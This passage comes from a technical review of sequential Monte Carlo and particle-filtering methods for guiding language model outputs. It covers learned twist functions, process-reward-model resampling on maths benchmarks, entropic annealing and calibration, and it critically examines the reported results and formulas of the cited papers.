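The next table separates the parts of the method. Every variant with weights or a compute-heavy check uses ten particles. Scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on a standard index of drug-likeness from 0 to 1.

| | Goals | Python | SQL | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.063 | 0.213 | 0.531 | 0.132 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | – | 0.559 | 0.189 |
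| Mask and weights | 0.083 | – | 0.597 | 0.228 |
| Mask, weights and resampling | 0.401 | – | 0.596 | 0.205 |
| Mask, costly check at the end | 0.289 | – | 0.581 | 0.392 |
| Mask, weights, costly check at the end | 0.257 | 0.346 | 0.618 | 0.404 |
| All parts, with resampling | 0.419 | 0.407 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

The last two rows differ only in resampling and in applying the compute-heavy check during generation. Together, these changes raised the score for goals by 16 points, for molecules by 17 and for Python by 6, but made no difference for SQL.

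Resampling helped for different reasons in different tasks. In the goals task, resampling on the grammar alone scored 0.401, close to the full method's 0.419. With 50 particles, the scores were 0.595 and 0.611, a difference well within the margin of error. The slow check therefore added little once there was resampling, although Loula and colleagues describe it as especially informative for this task. In the molecules task, resampling improved scores only when the slow check guided it, and resampling on the grammar alone had no effect.

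In the goals task, the versions with and without resampling have the same target, so they would give the same results with unlimited particles. At 50 particles, the version without resampling, which uses only the grammar and weights, still scored 0.069. Independent drafts very rarely include the texts that should have the most weight, whereas resampling builds them up in stages. Resampling also helped in the molecules task, where five resampled particles scored 0.552 and 50 independent drafts scored 0.389.

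Small models using the full method sometimes beat larger ones. A 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.517 on molecules, compared with 0.189 for the 8-billion-parameter model with a grammar mask. On SQL, the smaller model scored lower, at 0.348 compared with 0.559. The small model used ten particles while the large one generated a single text, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in size suggests. The slower checks took 0.3 to 31 milliseconds per token.

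Lew and colleagues' resampling without replacement did not improve on ordinary resampling. On SQL, it scored 0.607 with 15 candidate extensions per step, while the full method scored 0.620 with ten particles. The confidence intervals overlap.

Loula and colleagues also estimated how closely each method's output matched its target, using one typical problem from each task. The weights brought the output closer in all four tasks. Resampling brought it closer for goals and Python, but made no significant difference for molecules, the task where it raised the score most. Loula and colleagues attribute the better scores to better sampling. These estimates support that explanation only in part, and one problem per task is little evidence either way.

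Checks can also control sentence structure. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) combines sequential Monte Carlo with a tagger that tests whether each token fits a required parse tree. The F1 score for matching the required tree rose from 12 to about 93 for GPT2-large and from 35 to about 93 for Llama3-8B.

Most of these checks evaluate only the text generated so far. Running half a program can reveal a crash, but many programs that run without errors give the wrong answer. When the reward depends on the finished text, the sampler needs an estimate of how each particle's possible continuations will score.

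### A learned estimate of future reward

A twist function is a network trained to estimate a prefix's future value. Zhao and colleagues use its scores to set the intermediate targets of sequential Monte Carlo. The best twist is the prefix value itself, but multiplying it by a constant for each length works equally well, since resampling compares particles of the same length.

The twist determines the weights through the ratio rule, and it can also improve the proposal. For a given twist $\hat V$, the proposal with the least variable weights is

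$$q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1}) = \frac{p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\hat V(x_{1:t})}{\sum_v p(v\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\hat V(x_{1:t-1},v)}.$$

To keep the computation manageable, the twist network scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, as FaRMA does. The weight is then the sum in the formula's denominator divided by $\hat V(x_{1:t-1})$, so it no longer depends on the token drawn. At the final token, computing the actual reward may require a call to another model, so the proposal again uses the network's estimate. The last weight is also multiplied by the actual reward divided by that estimate, which keeps the final target correct.

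In the A/B example, a proposal based on exact values draws B 60% of the time instead of 20%. With four particles, 2.6% of runs then contain no B, compared with 41% with the base model's proposals. With the scorer that prefers A, the same kind of proposal draws B 11% of the time, and 62% of runs contain no B. All particles have equal weights after the first unit, so the effective sample size stays at its maximum and does not reveal the mistake.

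### Which scores go up and which go down

Zhao and colleagues train the twist by contrastive twist learning. For each prefix length, they minimise the KL divergence from the target's distribution over prefixes, $\pi^*$, to the distribution that the current twist implies, $\hat\pi$, which is proportional to $p\,\hat V$. One step of training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

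$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \hat V(x_{1:t})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \hat V(x_{1:t})\big].$$

The first average raises the scores of prefixes that occur under the target, and the second lowers the scores of prefixes that occur under the current twist. When a prefix occurs equally often under both, the two effects on its score cancel.

Suppose training starts with equal scores for A and B. The current distribution gives them 80% and 20%, but the target gives them 40% and 60%. A therefore gets a net push of 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and B gets +0.4. The scores stop changing when B's is six times A's, which matches the ratio of their true values, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for A.

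The training needs examples from the target. If the base model produces rewarded texts reasonably often, rejection sampling gives exact samples. Otherwise, sequential Monte Carlo generates finished texts using the current twist and weights them by their actual rewards. These samples are approximate, but they can improve as the twist improves. Each finished text provides examples at every length, because truncating a sample from the target gives a sample from the target's distribution over prefixes. For the downward push, importance sampling weights prefixes by the current twist alone.

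Minimising the KL divergence in this direction penalises a twist most for giving low probability to a prefix that is likely under the target. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction hoping that an early mistake would not lead to severe pruning. Other methods learn the same quantity differently.

| Method | What the network learns | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | To match the target's frequencies of prefixes | Texts from the target, exact or approximate |
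| SIXO | To tell the target's prefixes from the base model's | The same, plus texts from the base model |
| FUDGE | To predict the final reward from a prefix | Rollouts from the base model |
| Soft reinforcement learning | To make each score consistent with the scores one token later | Prefixes and the base model's next-token probabilities |

SIXO trains a classifier whose output gives the ratio between a prefix's probability under the target and under the base model. In the example, the ratios are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for A and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for B, which again differ by a factor of six. FUDGE treats the reward as the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, while the CD-FUDGE version from Mudgal and colleagues fits it by squared error. When rewards are rare, there is little signal to train these predictors on. If one text in 100,000 earns a reward, a batch of 1,000 rollouts contains no rewarded text 99%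 of the time.

The soft reinforcement learning loss is

$$\Big(\log \sum_{v} p(v\mid x_{1:t})\,\hat V(x_{1:t},v) - \log \hat V(x_{1:t})\Big)^2,$$

with the sum held fixed while the network updates the shorter prefix's score. At the end of the text, the network learns the logarithm of the actual reward. For rewards tilted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, this trains the tilted value discussed for openings P and Q, expressed on a logarithmic scale. A reward of exactly zero has no finite logarithm, so right-or-wrong rewards need some adjustment.

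Zhu and Lu compare these losses by the kind of error they control. Soft reinforcement learning reduces the Bellman error, the mismatch between a prefix's score and the average score of its one-unit extensions. Regression on rollouts reduces the error in predicting the final reward. A prefix score can have a small Bellman error everywhere and still be far off early in a long text, because small mismatches accumulate. Regression avoids that accumulation, but its labels are noisier. Zhu and Lu's February 2026 list of training methods consists of these four approaches.

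### Bounds on the normalising constant

Reading a few outputs does not show whether a sampler has reached its target distribution, because the sampler might produce excellent answers of one kind and never produce another kind that the target contains. Zhao and colleagues test for this by bounding the logarithm of $Z$, the target's normalising constant, from above and below.

When sequential Monte Carlo resamples at every step, it estimates $Z$ by multiplying the average weights of all the steps,

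$$\hat Z = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_t^{(i)}.$$

The estimate $\hat Z$ is right on average, but the average of $\log\hat Z$ over many runs is a lower bound on $\log Z$, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

The upper bound requires one exact sample from the target. The algorithm plants this text among the particles, and at least one particle must carry it forward at every resampling, while the others behave as usual. These runs overestimate $\log Z$ on average. Planting the text guarantees that the run includes a region the sampler might have missed.

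In a simple version of the example, A and B are complete texts with rewards of 0.1 and 0.6, and the base model writes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Their expected reward is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, so the true value is log 0.2 = −1.61.

| Number of drafts | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.94 | −1.23 | 0.72 |
| 4 | −1.74 | −1.49 | 0.25 |

The gap is an upper bound on the sum of two KL divergences, one in each direction, between the target and the distribution of texts that the sampler returns. A small gap therefore means the sampler is close to its target. The divergence from the sampler to the target is high when the sampler produces texts that are unlikely under the target, and the reverse divergence is high when it misses texts that are likely under the target. A sampler that always produced B would have a divergence of only 0.51 in the first direction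 but an infinite one in the second, because it would never produce A.

Once the bounds have fixed $\log Z$, they can also help test a fine-tuned model or any other sampler $q$ whose probabilities are known:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)\,r(x)}\right]+\log Z.$$

The upper bound requires that one exact sample, which is hardest to get when rewarded texts are rare. Without the upper bound, a low lower bound could mean either a poor sampler or a small $Z$. The test also does not check the reward model, so a sampler can match its target exactly and still produce texts that the reward model overrates.

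### How close the samplers came

In the hardest test, a small model trained on children's stories continued "Once upon a time, there was a", and the target kept only stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of stories to find one. Zhao and colleagues trained a contrastive twist with approximate examples and compared the bounds for up to 2,048 samples.

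With the base model as proposal and no resampling, the sampler generally found no qualifying story. Resampling with the learned twist eventually brought the two bounds together, but it needed many particles. Putting the twist into the proposal brought them together with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then neither helped nor hurt, because the proposal was good enough to leave little to correct. Most of the benefit in this test came from learning a better proposal.

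The next experiments measured the quality of a single text drawn with each method, without resampling. One target favoured stories in proportion to the classifier's probability that they were toxic, and another favoured one-star reviews by GPT2-Medium that begin "I bought this". In the infilling task, the model had to write 15 tokens that lead into a given ten-token ending. Each cell gives the divergence from the sampler to the target, then the divergence from the target to the sampler, and lower is better for both.

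| | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Soft reinforcement learning twist | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| SIXO twist | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| FUDGE twist | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

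DPG and PPO train the proposal directly, without a twist. PPO minimises the divergence from the proposal to the target, and DPG minimises the divergence from the target to the proposal. On toxic stories, PPO did best on the divergence it minimises and noticeably worse on the other, as expected of a method that concentrates on some of the target's texts and undersamples others.

Contrastive learning was the best way to train a twist on the first two tasks. On infilling, DPG did best, and SIXO also beat contrastive learning. Exact training examples are easy to make for infilling. The base model writes 25 tokens and the last ten become the required ending, so the first 15 are an exact sample from the target for that ending. DPG can use such examples directly. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact samples are available and contrastive learning when they are not. The models are small and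 the texts short by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for long reasoning.

### Twists for step-by-step mathematics

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024) starts from weighted majority voting, which picks the answer whose samples have the highest total score. Feng and colleagues point out that this is importance sampling with the base model as the proposal, and that each total estimates how much of the tilted target's probability falls on that answer. The totals are unreliable for long solutions unless there are many samples, so they resample after each reasoning step.

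A reasoning step contains many tokens, which makes Zhao and colleagues' proposal infeasible, because it would have to sum over every possible step. Feng and colleagues use the base model as proposal instead, and this changes which twist is best. The prefix value makes every weight equal only when the proposal uses it too. With the base model as proposal and a right-or-wrong reward, they show that the twist that minimises the variance of the next weight, working backwards from the end, is the square root of the prefix value. The weight for one step is then

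$$w_t \propto \sqrt{\frac{V^*(x_{1:t})}{V^*(x_{1:t-1})}}.$$

Taking the square root of the value makes the selection milder. In the A/B example, B's score is 2.4 times A's instead of six times, and resampling leaves 62% of particles on A. Only one A particle in ten will succeed, so estimating A's total reliably takes more particles than A's share of the target would give it. Using the square root instead of the value itself reduces the variance of the final weights by about a fifth.

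A user who wants as many correct solutions as possible may prefer to resample on the value, which selects more strongly than resampling on the square root. With unlimited particles, 40% of solutions would be correct after resampling on the value, compared with 29% after resampling on the square root. Feng and colleagues optimise the estimated totals because they choose the final answer by a weighted vote.

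Their value network learns by regression on solutions sampled from the base model, so it needs no human labels for individual steps. They tested the method on GSM8K and MATH with fine-tuned versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llemma and DeepSeek. The method consistently improved both solution quality and the accuracy of the vote.

### The cost of training a twist

Changing the reward or the base model generally requires training a new twist. Loula and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer hand-written checks, which work unchanged with a different base model. Zhao and colleagues' infilling network takes the required ending as an extra input, so the same twist can be used for many endings without retraining, but it still estimates values for a single base model.

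A twist is also least reliable for prefixes that rarely appeared in training. In the A/B example, 60% of correct answers begin with B, but 60% of batches of four base-model drafts contain no correct answer that begins with B. In those batches, contrastive learning has no example that would raise B's score, and an incorrect B draft can lower it. Larger batches solve this for an opening that the base model writes a fifth of the time. For an opening it writes once in 10,000 drafts, the twist's score depends on what it learned from other prefixes. If that score is too low, a proposal based on the twist will generate the opening even less often than the base model does.

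## Particle filtering with a process reward model on mathematics

Taking scores from an existing PRM is simpler than training a twist. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues did this for mathematics in *Rollout Roulette* (2025), using unmodified base models. Most of their scores come from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba trained.

### Solutions in which every step passes

Puri and colleagues start from a state-space model, which describes something hidden that changes over time and produces noisy readings. Here the hidden states are the steps of a solution, and the base model determines how one step leads to the next. The reading after each step is "accepted" or "not accepted", and the PRM's score $s_t$, between 0 and 1, serves as the probability of "accepted". The filter then samples solutions on the condition that every reading is "accepted":

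$$\pi(x_{1:T}) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\, s_t.$$

This is a tilted target whose reward is the product of the step scores, which Lightman and colleagues used to rank finished solutions.

The algorithm follows the usual sequential Monte Carlo cycle, with the base model proposing one reasoning step at a time. After each step, the program resamples the particles, favouring those with high PRM scores. Finished solutions stay in the population, so later rounds can still copy or drop them. Once all particles have finished, a reward model scores the answers and the program returns the highest-scoring one.

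A PRM scores every step of a prefix, and the program must reduce these scores to one number. Puri and colleagues compare four ways of doing this. The first three use the last score, the minimum or the product, so step scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.8, 0.5 or 0.36. In the fourth, which they call model aggregation, the PRM reads the whole partial solution at once and gives it a single score. On 100 problems from MATH500, model aggregation improved most as the number of particles grew.

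The product matches the formula only if each resampling uses the new step's score alone. If each resampling uses the whole product instead, the first step's score, which is based on the least text, counts ten times in a ten-step solution, while the last step's score counts once.

### How the weighting rule changes the target

In the formula, each particle's chance of being resampled is proportional to its new score $s_t$. The printed algorithm instead applies a softmax, which makes the chance proportional to $\exp(s_t)$. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* mentions a third option, using $\log\big(s_t/(1-s_t)\big)$ as the log-weight, which makes the chance proportional to the odds.

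These rules lead to different final distributions. Each resampling multiplies a text's expected share of a large population by its weight, up to a constant shared by all particles. After T rounds, the text's share is proportional to its probability under the base model times the product of its weights from those rounds.

| Rule | Weight | Split between scores of 0.9 and 0.3 | Final distribution: $p(x)$ times |
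|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $\exp(s_t)$ | 65/35 | $\exp(s_1+\dots+s_T)$ |
| Direct proportion | $s_t$ | 75/25 | $s_1 s_2\cdots s_T$ |
| Odds | $s_t/(1-s_t)$ | 95/5 | the product of the odds |
| Ratio rule | $s_t/s_{t-1}$ | 40/60, if the previous scores were 0.9 and 0.2 | $s_T$ |

The ratio rule reverses the order in this example because it weights each particle only by the relative change in its score. The second particle's score rose from 0.2 to 0.3. The first particle already scored 0.9, and earlier rounds have copied it for that score.

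Small differences in score also accumulate over many steps. Suppose one solution scores 0.9 at each of 20 steps and another scores 0.8. The first solution's cumulative weight is 10.5 times the second's under direct proportion, 7.4 times under softmax and about 11 million times under the odds, but only 1.125 times under the ratio rule.

The right rule depends on what the score means. Weighting particles in direct proportion to the score suits a PRM that judges the current step, because each score adds new information. Zhang and colleagues use "PRM" in this sense, so the formal model fits their PRM. If the score instead estimates the prefix value, it already accounts for the rest of the solution, and direct proportion counts the same prospects again at every step, which the ratio rule avoids.

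When weights are directly proportional to scores, a finished solution that scores 0.95 gains in every round on an unfinished one that stays at 0.6. After five rounds, its expected share has grown ten times as much, which favours short solutions that score well. Under the ratio rule, an unchanged score has a weight of 1, so neither solution gains on the other.

The next table applies the rules to the A/B example. Resampling happens once, after the first unit, and finished answers are checked exactly. The middle columns show A's share of the correct answers with unlimited particles, and the last two show the chance that four particles produce a correct answer.

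| | A's share, exact values | A's share, scorer that prefers A | Correct, exact values | Correct, scorer that prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 29% | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| Direct proportion | 10% | 57% | 68% | 49% |
| Odds | 5% | 70% | 70% | 45% |
| Ratio rule | 40% | 40% | 68% | 49% |

Only the ratio rule ends with the same distribution under both scorers. It matches direct proportion in the last two columns because both openings extend the same empty prefix, so the two rules resample identically. Softmax stays close to best-of-four, which is correct 59% of the time, gaining little from good scores and losing less from bad ones.

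### Why sampling might tolerate errors

Puri and colleagues argue that beam search is sensitive to individual scoring errors because it looks for the mode of the target, the single most probable solution. A particle filter samples from what they call the typical set, the solutions that together hold most of the probability. Suppose the PRM overrates one flawed solution, giving it 5% of the target probability, while 95 sound solutions have 1% each. A perfect maximiser would always return the flawed solution, but a perfect sampler would return it only 5% of the time.

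The paper also gives a real case in which the PRM scored the first step of a correct solution below the first step of a wrong one, so beam search could discard the correct solution. If two particles score 0.9 and 0.3, keeping only the best always loses the second. Drawing two new particles with replacement loses it 56% of the time if the weights are proportional to the scores, and 42% of the time if they are a softmax of the scores.

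This protection works best against isolated errors. When the scorer overrates a whole family of solutions, such as everything that begins with A, most of the typical set can be wrong too. The program also returns the finished solution with the highest score, so it can still return an overrated one.

Puri and colleagues state a theorem that the filter's average accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy under their formal target. This cannot hold for every number of particles, because with one particle resampling changes nothing and the average accuracy is the base model's. Such estimates generally approach the right value only as the number of particles grows, and only if the program resamples by the rule the target requires.

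### Results on MATH500 and AIME

In an early version of the paper, Llama-3.1-8B solved 49.9% of MATH500 with a single answer. With a budget of 64, it solved 65.7% using DVTS and 74.4% using particle filtering. The later version uses a budget of 32 and adds beam search.

| MATH500 accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single greedy answer | 54.4% | 70.0% | 79.6% |
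| Majority vote | 61.0% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Best-of-32 | 67.8% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Beam search | 76.2% | 83.0% | 86.9% |
| DVTS | 76.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Particle filtering | 79.3% | 84.6% | 87.7% |

Particle filtering scored highest with all three models, but it led the best alternative by only 2.7, 1.6 and 0.8 points. The 0.8-point lead is four problems out of 500. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, particle filtering solved six, seven and ten, while the best alternative solved five, six and seven.

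The gap was wider in Puri and colleagues' scaling tests with Llama models. To match particle filtering with eight particles, DVTS needed a budget of 32 with the 1-billion-parameter model and 128 with the 8-billion-parameter model. They describe this as a 4 to 16 times better scaling rate for particle filtering.

The comparison with OpenAI's models attracted attention at the time. On MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 particles scored slightly above o1-preview (87.0%) and well above GPT-4o (76.2%). On AIME, o1-preview was still ahead, with 12 problems solved. Newer models have long overtaken both of these 2024 models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

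Puri and colleagues also compared their filter with Feng and colleagues' twisted sampler. With the same DeepSeek base model, the filter scored 75.4% on MATH500, 14.6 points higher than the sampler, using fewer than half the samples. But Puri and colleagues used a PRM trained by others, while Feng and colleagues trained their own value network, so the difference may come from the scorer instead of the sampling.

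Two smaller tests used the same mathematics PRM in other fields. On 325 chemistry questions, particle filtering scored 84.2%, compared with 80.9% for best-of-N. On 150 finance questions, it scored 70.3%, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote, a difference of two or three questions.

### Overconfident scores and lost particles

In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers later described how this filter fails. They cut off solutions to 128 MATH500 problems at 1,000 tokens and compared the PRM's scores with the chance of a correct answer, estimated from samples. The scores were consistently too high, and more so with a weaker PRM. Part of the gap may arise because a PRM that judges steps does not estimate the prefix value.

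Large differences between early scores can make a population collapse when the available text does not justify them, but high scores alone do not. If two prefixes have true values of 0.6 and 0.3, resampling in direct proportion to exact scores splits the population 67/33. If the PRM overrates them at 0.95 and 0.90, the split is 51/49, which preserves more variety. Giannone and colleagues argue that early scores should be conservative and similar to one another, because the first few steps are weak evidence of the outcome.

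When the scores differ too much, resampling fills the population with copies of a few particles, a failure called particle impoverishment. In their example, four particles have weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. If the program draws each new particle independently, all four are copies of the first 85% of the time. If the first particle contains a mistake, any correct alternatives are lost.

Softmax on raw scores could not produce such weights. Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most 2.72 times the smallest, which keeps the effective sample size above 78% of N in any one round. Giannone and colleagues write their rule as a softmax, but their pseudo-code takes the logarithm of each score first, which makes the weights proportional to the scores. Their diagnosis therefore applies to proportional weights and may not apply to the softmax in Puri and colleagues' printed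 algorithm. Even when the weights differ little, though, many rounds of resampling gradually reduce the number of distinct ancestors the particles have.

They support the diagnosis with a strong correlation between effective sample size and accuracy on AIME 2025. Wang, Yu and colleagues similarly found in *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* that a low minimum effective sample size strongly predicts failure. Neither correlation shows that collapse causes the failures, because on an easy problem most particles may be correct so far and score alike, which makes both effective sample size and accuracy high.

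### Entropic annealing

Entropic particle filtering, Giannone and colleagues' remedy, flattens the weights when variety is low. It acts only in the first half of the solution, and only when the effective sample size is at most half of N. The program then computes a temperature $\tau_t$ and resamples with new weights:

$$\tau_t = \frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right), \qquad w_t \propto s_t^{\,1/\tau_t}.$$

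A temperature of 1 gives direct proportion, and a higher temperature moves the weights closer together. In the example with four particles, the effective sample size is 1.1, so the temperature at the start is 3.7. This lowers the leading particle's weight from 96% to 52% and raises the effective sample size to 2.9. With the same scores, the leading particle's weight would be 61% a quarter of the way through and 77% halfway through.

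The printed formula and the accompanying text disagree about the end of the schedule. According to the text, $1/\tau_t$ approaches 1, which would restore direct proportion. But the factor $1-t/T$ goes to zero, so under the formula the temperature also goes to zero and the highest-scoring particle gets all the weight. The pseudo-code keeps the temperature at or above 1, in agreement with the text. The discrepancy should not affect the reported experiments, because $1-t/T$ is at least one half in the first half of a solution and $N/\mathrm{ESS}$ is at least 2 whenever annealing is active, so the formula already gives a temperature of at least 1.

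Annealing also changes the final distribution. A sampler could preserve the original target by carrying the unused factor of each score, $s_t^{\,1-1/\tau_t}$, forward as a weight. The pseudo-code discards this factor and computes new weights from the next score.

Entropic filtering also replaces the ordinary filter's N independent draws with systematic resampling, which makes a single random draw and uses it to place N evenly spaced pointers along the list of weights. With four particles, systematic resampling always keeps exactly one copy of a particle whose weight is 0.25, while independent draws would lose it 32% of the time. This could account for some of the improvement, although Wang and Yu's group found that the choice of resampling scheme made little difference in their sampler.

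### Looking one step ahead

A second addition, look-ahead modulation, adjusts the particles' weights before resampling. The base model writes a trial next step for each particle, the PRM scores it, and the program multiplies the particle's weight by that score. The program then discards the trial step.

Suppose two particles score 0.9 and 0.6, but their trial steps score 0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying each particle's score by its trial step's score gives 0.27 and 0.48, so the split changes from 60/40 to 36/64. A trial step can reveal that a prefix with a good score is about to go wrong, but a single one may be unrepresentative.

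The idea comes from the auxiliary particle filter, introduced in 1999. That filter later divides by the look-ahead factor so that looking ahead does not change the target distribution. Giannone and colleagues' pseudo-code does not include this division. The quality of the next step is therefore counted twice, first as a prediction before the step is generated and again when the PRM scores the generated step.

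Look-ahead adds about 50% to the computation in the worst case. The program used look-ahead in only 10–12% of steps, because it does so only when the effective sample size is low.

### Mixed results and small samples

The main comparison uses random subsets of 128 problems from each benchmark. DeepMath and Omni-MATH are harder collections than MATH500.

| Accuracy | MATH500, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | Omni-MATH, 1.5B | MATH500, 7B | DeepMath, 7B | Omni-MATH, 7B |
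|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 57.8% | 20.3% | 10.2% | 68.0% | 32.0% | 9.4% |
| Beam search | 62.5% | 21.1% | 9.4% | 66.4% | 32.0% | 10.9% |
| Particle filtering | 60.2% | 22.7% | 8.6% | 70.3% | 34.4% | 10.2% |
| Entropic filtering | 66.4% | 25.0% | 10.2% | 71.1% | 35.9% | 10.9% |

On MATH500 with the smaller model, entropic filtering beat beam search, which beat ordinary particle filtering. Entropic filtering's gain of 6.2 points over the ordinary filter amounts to eight problems, and the gain in the other five columns is one to three problems. On GSM8K, the two filters tied when using the smaller model, and entropic filtering did slightly worse with the larger one.

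An accuracy near 60% on 128 problems has a standard error of about 4.3 points. Comparing two methods on the same problems reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but most of these differences could still be due to chance. An appendix gives averages over three runs with margins of about 1.5 points on MATH500. Those margins match the standard error for 1,000 independent answers. Three runs over 128 problems provide far fewer, so the margins make the results look more certain than they are.

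The AIME results are also mixed. Giannone and colleagues average accuracy over budgets from 2 to 32 particles, for four base models and two years of the contest. Entropic filtering beats the ordinary filter in all eight comparisons when the average gives more weight to large budgets, but each filter wins four when it gives more weight to small ones. They list as a limitation that the advantage is greatest at small budgets, but their averages over this range suggest the opposite.

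Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Entropic filtering's accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025 is the same as for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 at each of the five budgets. Its two largest average gains over the ordinary filter are in these two rows. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

Adding look-ahead raised accuracy further on AIME. With Qwen3-1.7B on the 2025 contest, average accuracy over the five budgets was 18.6% for the ordinary filter, 20.8% for entropic filtering and 23.0% for entropic filtering with look-ahead.

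Raising the limit on answer length also improved scores, especially with entropic filtering. With up to 4,000 tokens per answer, Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode scored 20.0% on AIME 2025 with the ordinary filter and 18.9% with entropic filtering. With up to 12,000 tokens, the scores were 26.6% and 38.9%. The ordinary filter tended to settle on short answers, which may be why it gained less. The same model in reasoning mode scored 35.5% without particle filtering, with up to 32,000 tokens.

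Comparing methods at the same number of particles also hides differences in running time. In a test on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and a budget of 32, the ordinary filter took 1.7 times as long as best-of-N, entropic filtering 2.3 times, and the version with look-ahead 2.6 times.

### Calibrating the scores

Another approach is to correct the scores themselves. A scorer is calibrated if, among prefixes it scores at 0.7, about 70% lead to correct answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calibrates scores to the prefix value for a right-or-wrong reward. After this calibration, the ratio rule is the appropriate one, because the score no longer describes only the current step.

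Calibration matters less for beam search than for resampling. The paper points out that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves their ranking unchanged. Beam search at a fixed width uses only the ranking, so it would keep the same prefixes. The weights in a particle filter would change because they depend on the sizes of the scores.

*Know What You Don't Know* proposes using the scores mainly to set the number of candidates for each problem. If each independent attempt has a 50% chance of success, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one correct answer. If the true rate is only 10%, five attempts give a 41% chance, and reaching 95% takes 29 attempts. An overconfident scorer would therefore lead to too few attempts on hard problems.

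The method predicts several quantiles of the success probability to show how uncertain the estimate is. For example, a 10% quantile of 0.2 means there is a 10% chance that the true success rate is below 0.2. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that separately predicted quantiles can cross, so that the 10% quantile is higher than the 50% quantile, which is impossible. It instead uses conditional optimal transport, which learns to map one distribution onto another given the PRM's internal representation of the prefix. This gives a single function that never decreases, so the quantiles cannot cross, and users can read off any confidence level without retraining.

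Calibration requires examples with known outcomes, and the correction may not carry over to a different base model. Entropic annealing doesn't require training on such examples. Giannone and colleagues report that it reached 26.4% accuracy on two years of AIME problems combined, compared with 18.3% for a calibrated method with an adaptive budget. An adaptive budget is partly meant to save computation, so accuracy alone doesn't show which method is better.

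### The base model's own confidence as a weight

Some 2026 methods use the base model's own probabilities instead of a PRM. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling* computes the entropy $H_t$ of the next-token probabilities in each particle's latest step and multiplies the particle's weight by $\exp(-H_t)$. This favours particles whose latest step had less uncertain next-token predictions. Compared with independent sampling, the method raised the accuracy of individual answers on hard AIME problems by an average of 6.1 points.

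Entropies can vary widely, so a single particle could take nearly all the weight. To prevent this, the program subtracts the population's average entropy, divides by the standard deviation and applies a softmax. The formula omits a minus sign, so as printed it would favour the least confident particles. The normalisation also magnifies small differences. With the sign corrected, four evenly spaced entropies give the most confident particle about 60% of the weight, whether they run from 0.1 to 0.4 or from 0.500 to 0.503.

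Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, apply a similar idea to masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order. Ordinary decoding keeps the tokens with the highest confidence scores at each step. Luo and colleagues generate N texts in parallel, weight each one by the product of the probabilities of its newly accepted tokens, and resample when the effective sample size falls below N/2.

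With four particles and texts of 512 tokens, accuracy on MATH rose from 41.4% to 45.4% for LLaDA-1.5 and from 44.6% to 47.6% for Dream-7B. On GSM8K, it rose from 80.4% to 82.0% for LLaDA and stayed at 78.0% for Dream. Dream improved more on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 45.1% to 53.7%. Running four particles takes several times the computation of generating one text, so part of the gain may come from having more attempts to choose from.

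Weighting each text from a language model by its own probability changes the target from $p(x)$ to $p(x)^2$. Wang and colleagues deliberately sample from a power of the base model's distribution because earlier work had found that this can approach the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. That work generated samples one after another, which is slow. With parallel particles, the 95th-percentile completion time on MATH500 problems fell from 1,318 to 74 seconds at a budget of 128, and accuracy was 80.6%. Part of the speedup comes from reordering the model's stored computations when particles are copied, which avoids reprocessing their prefixes.

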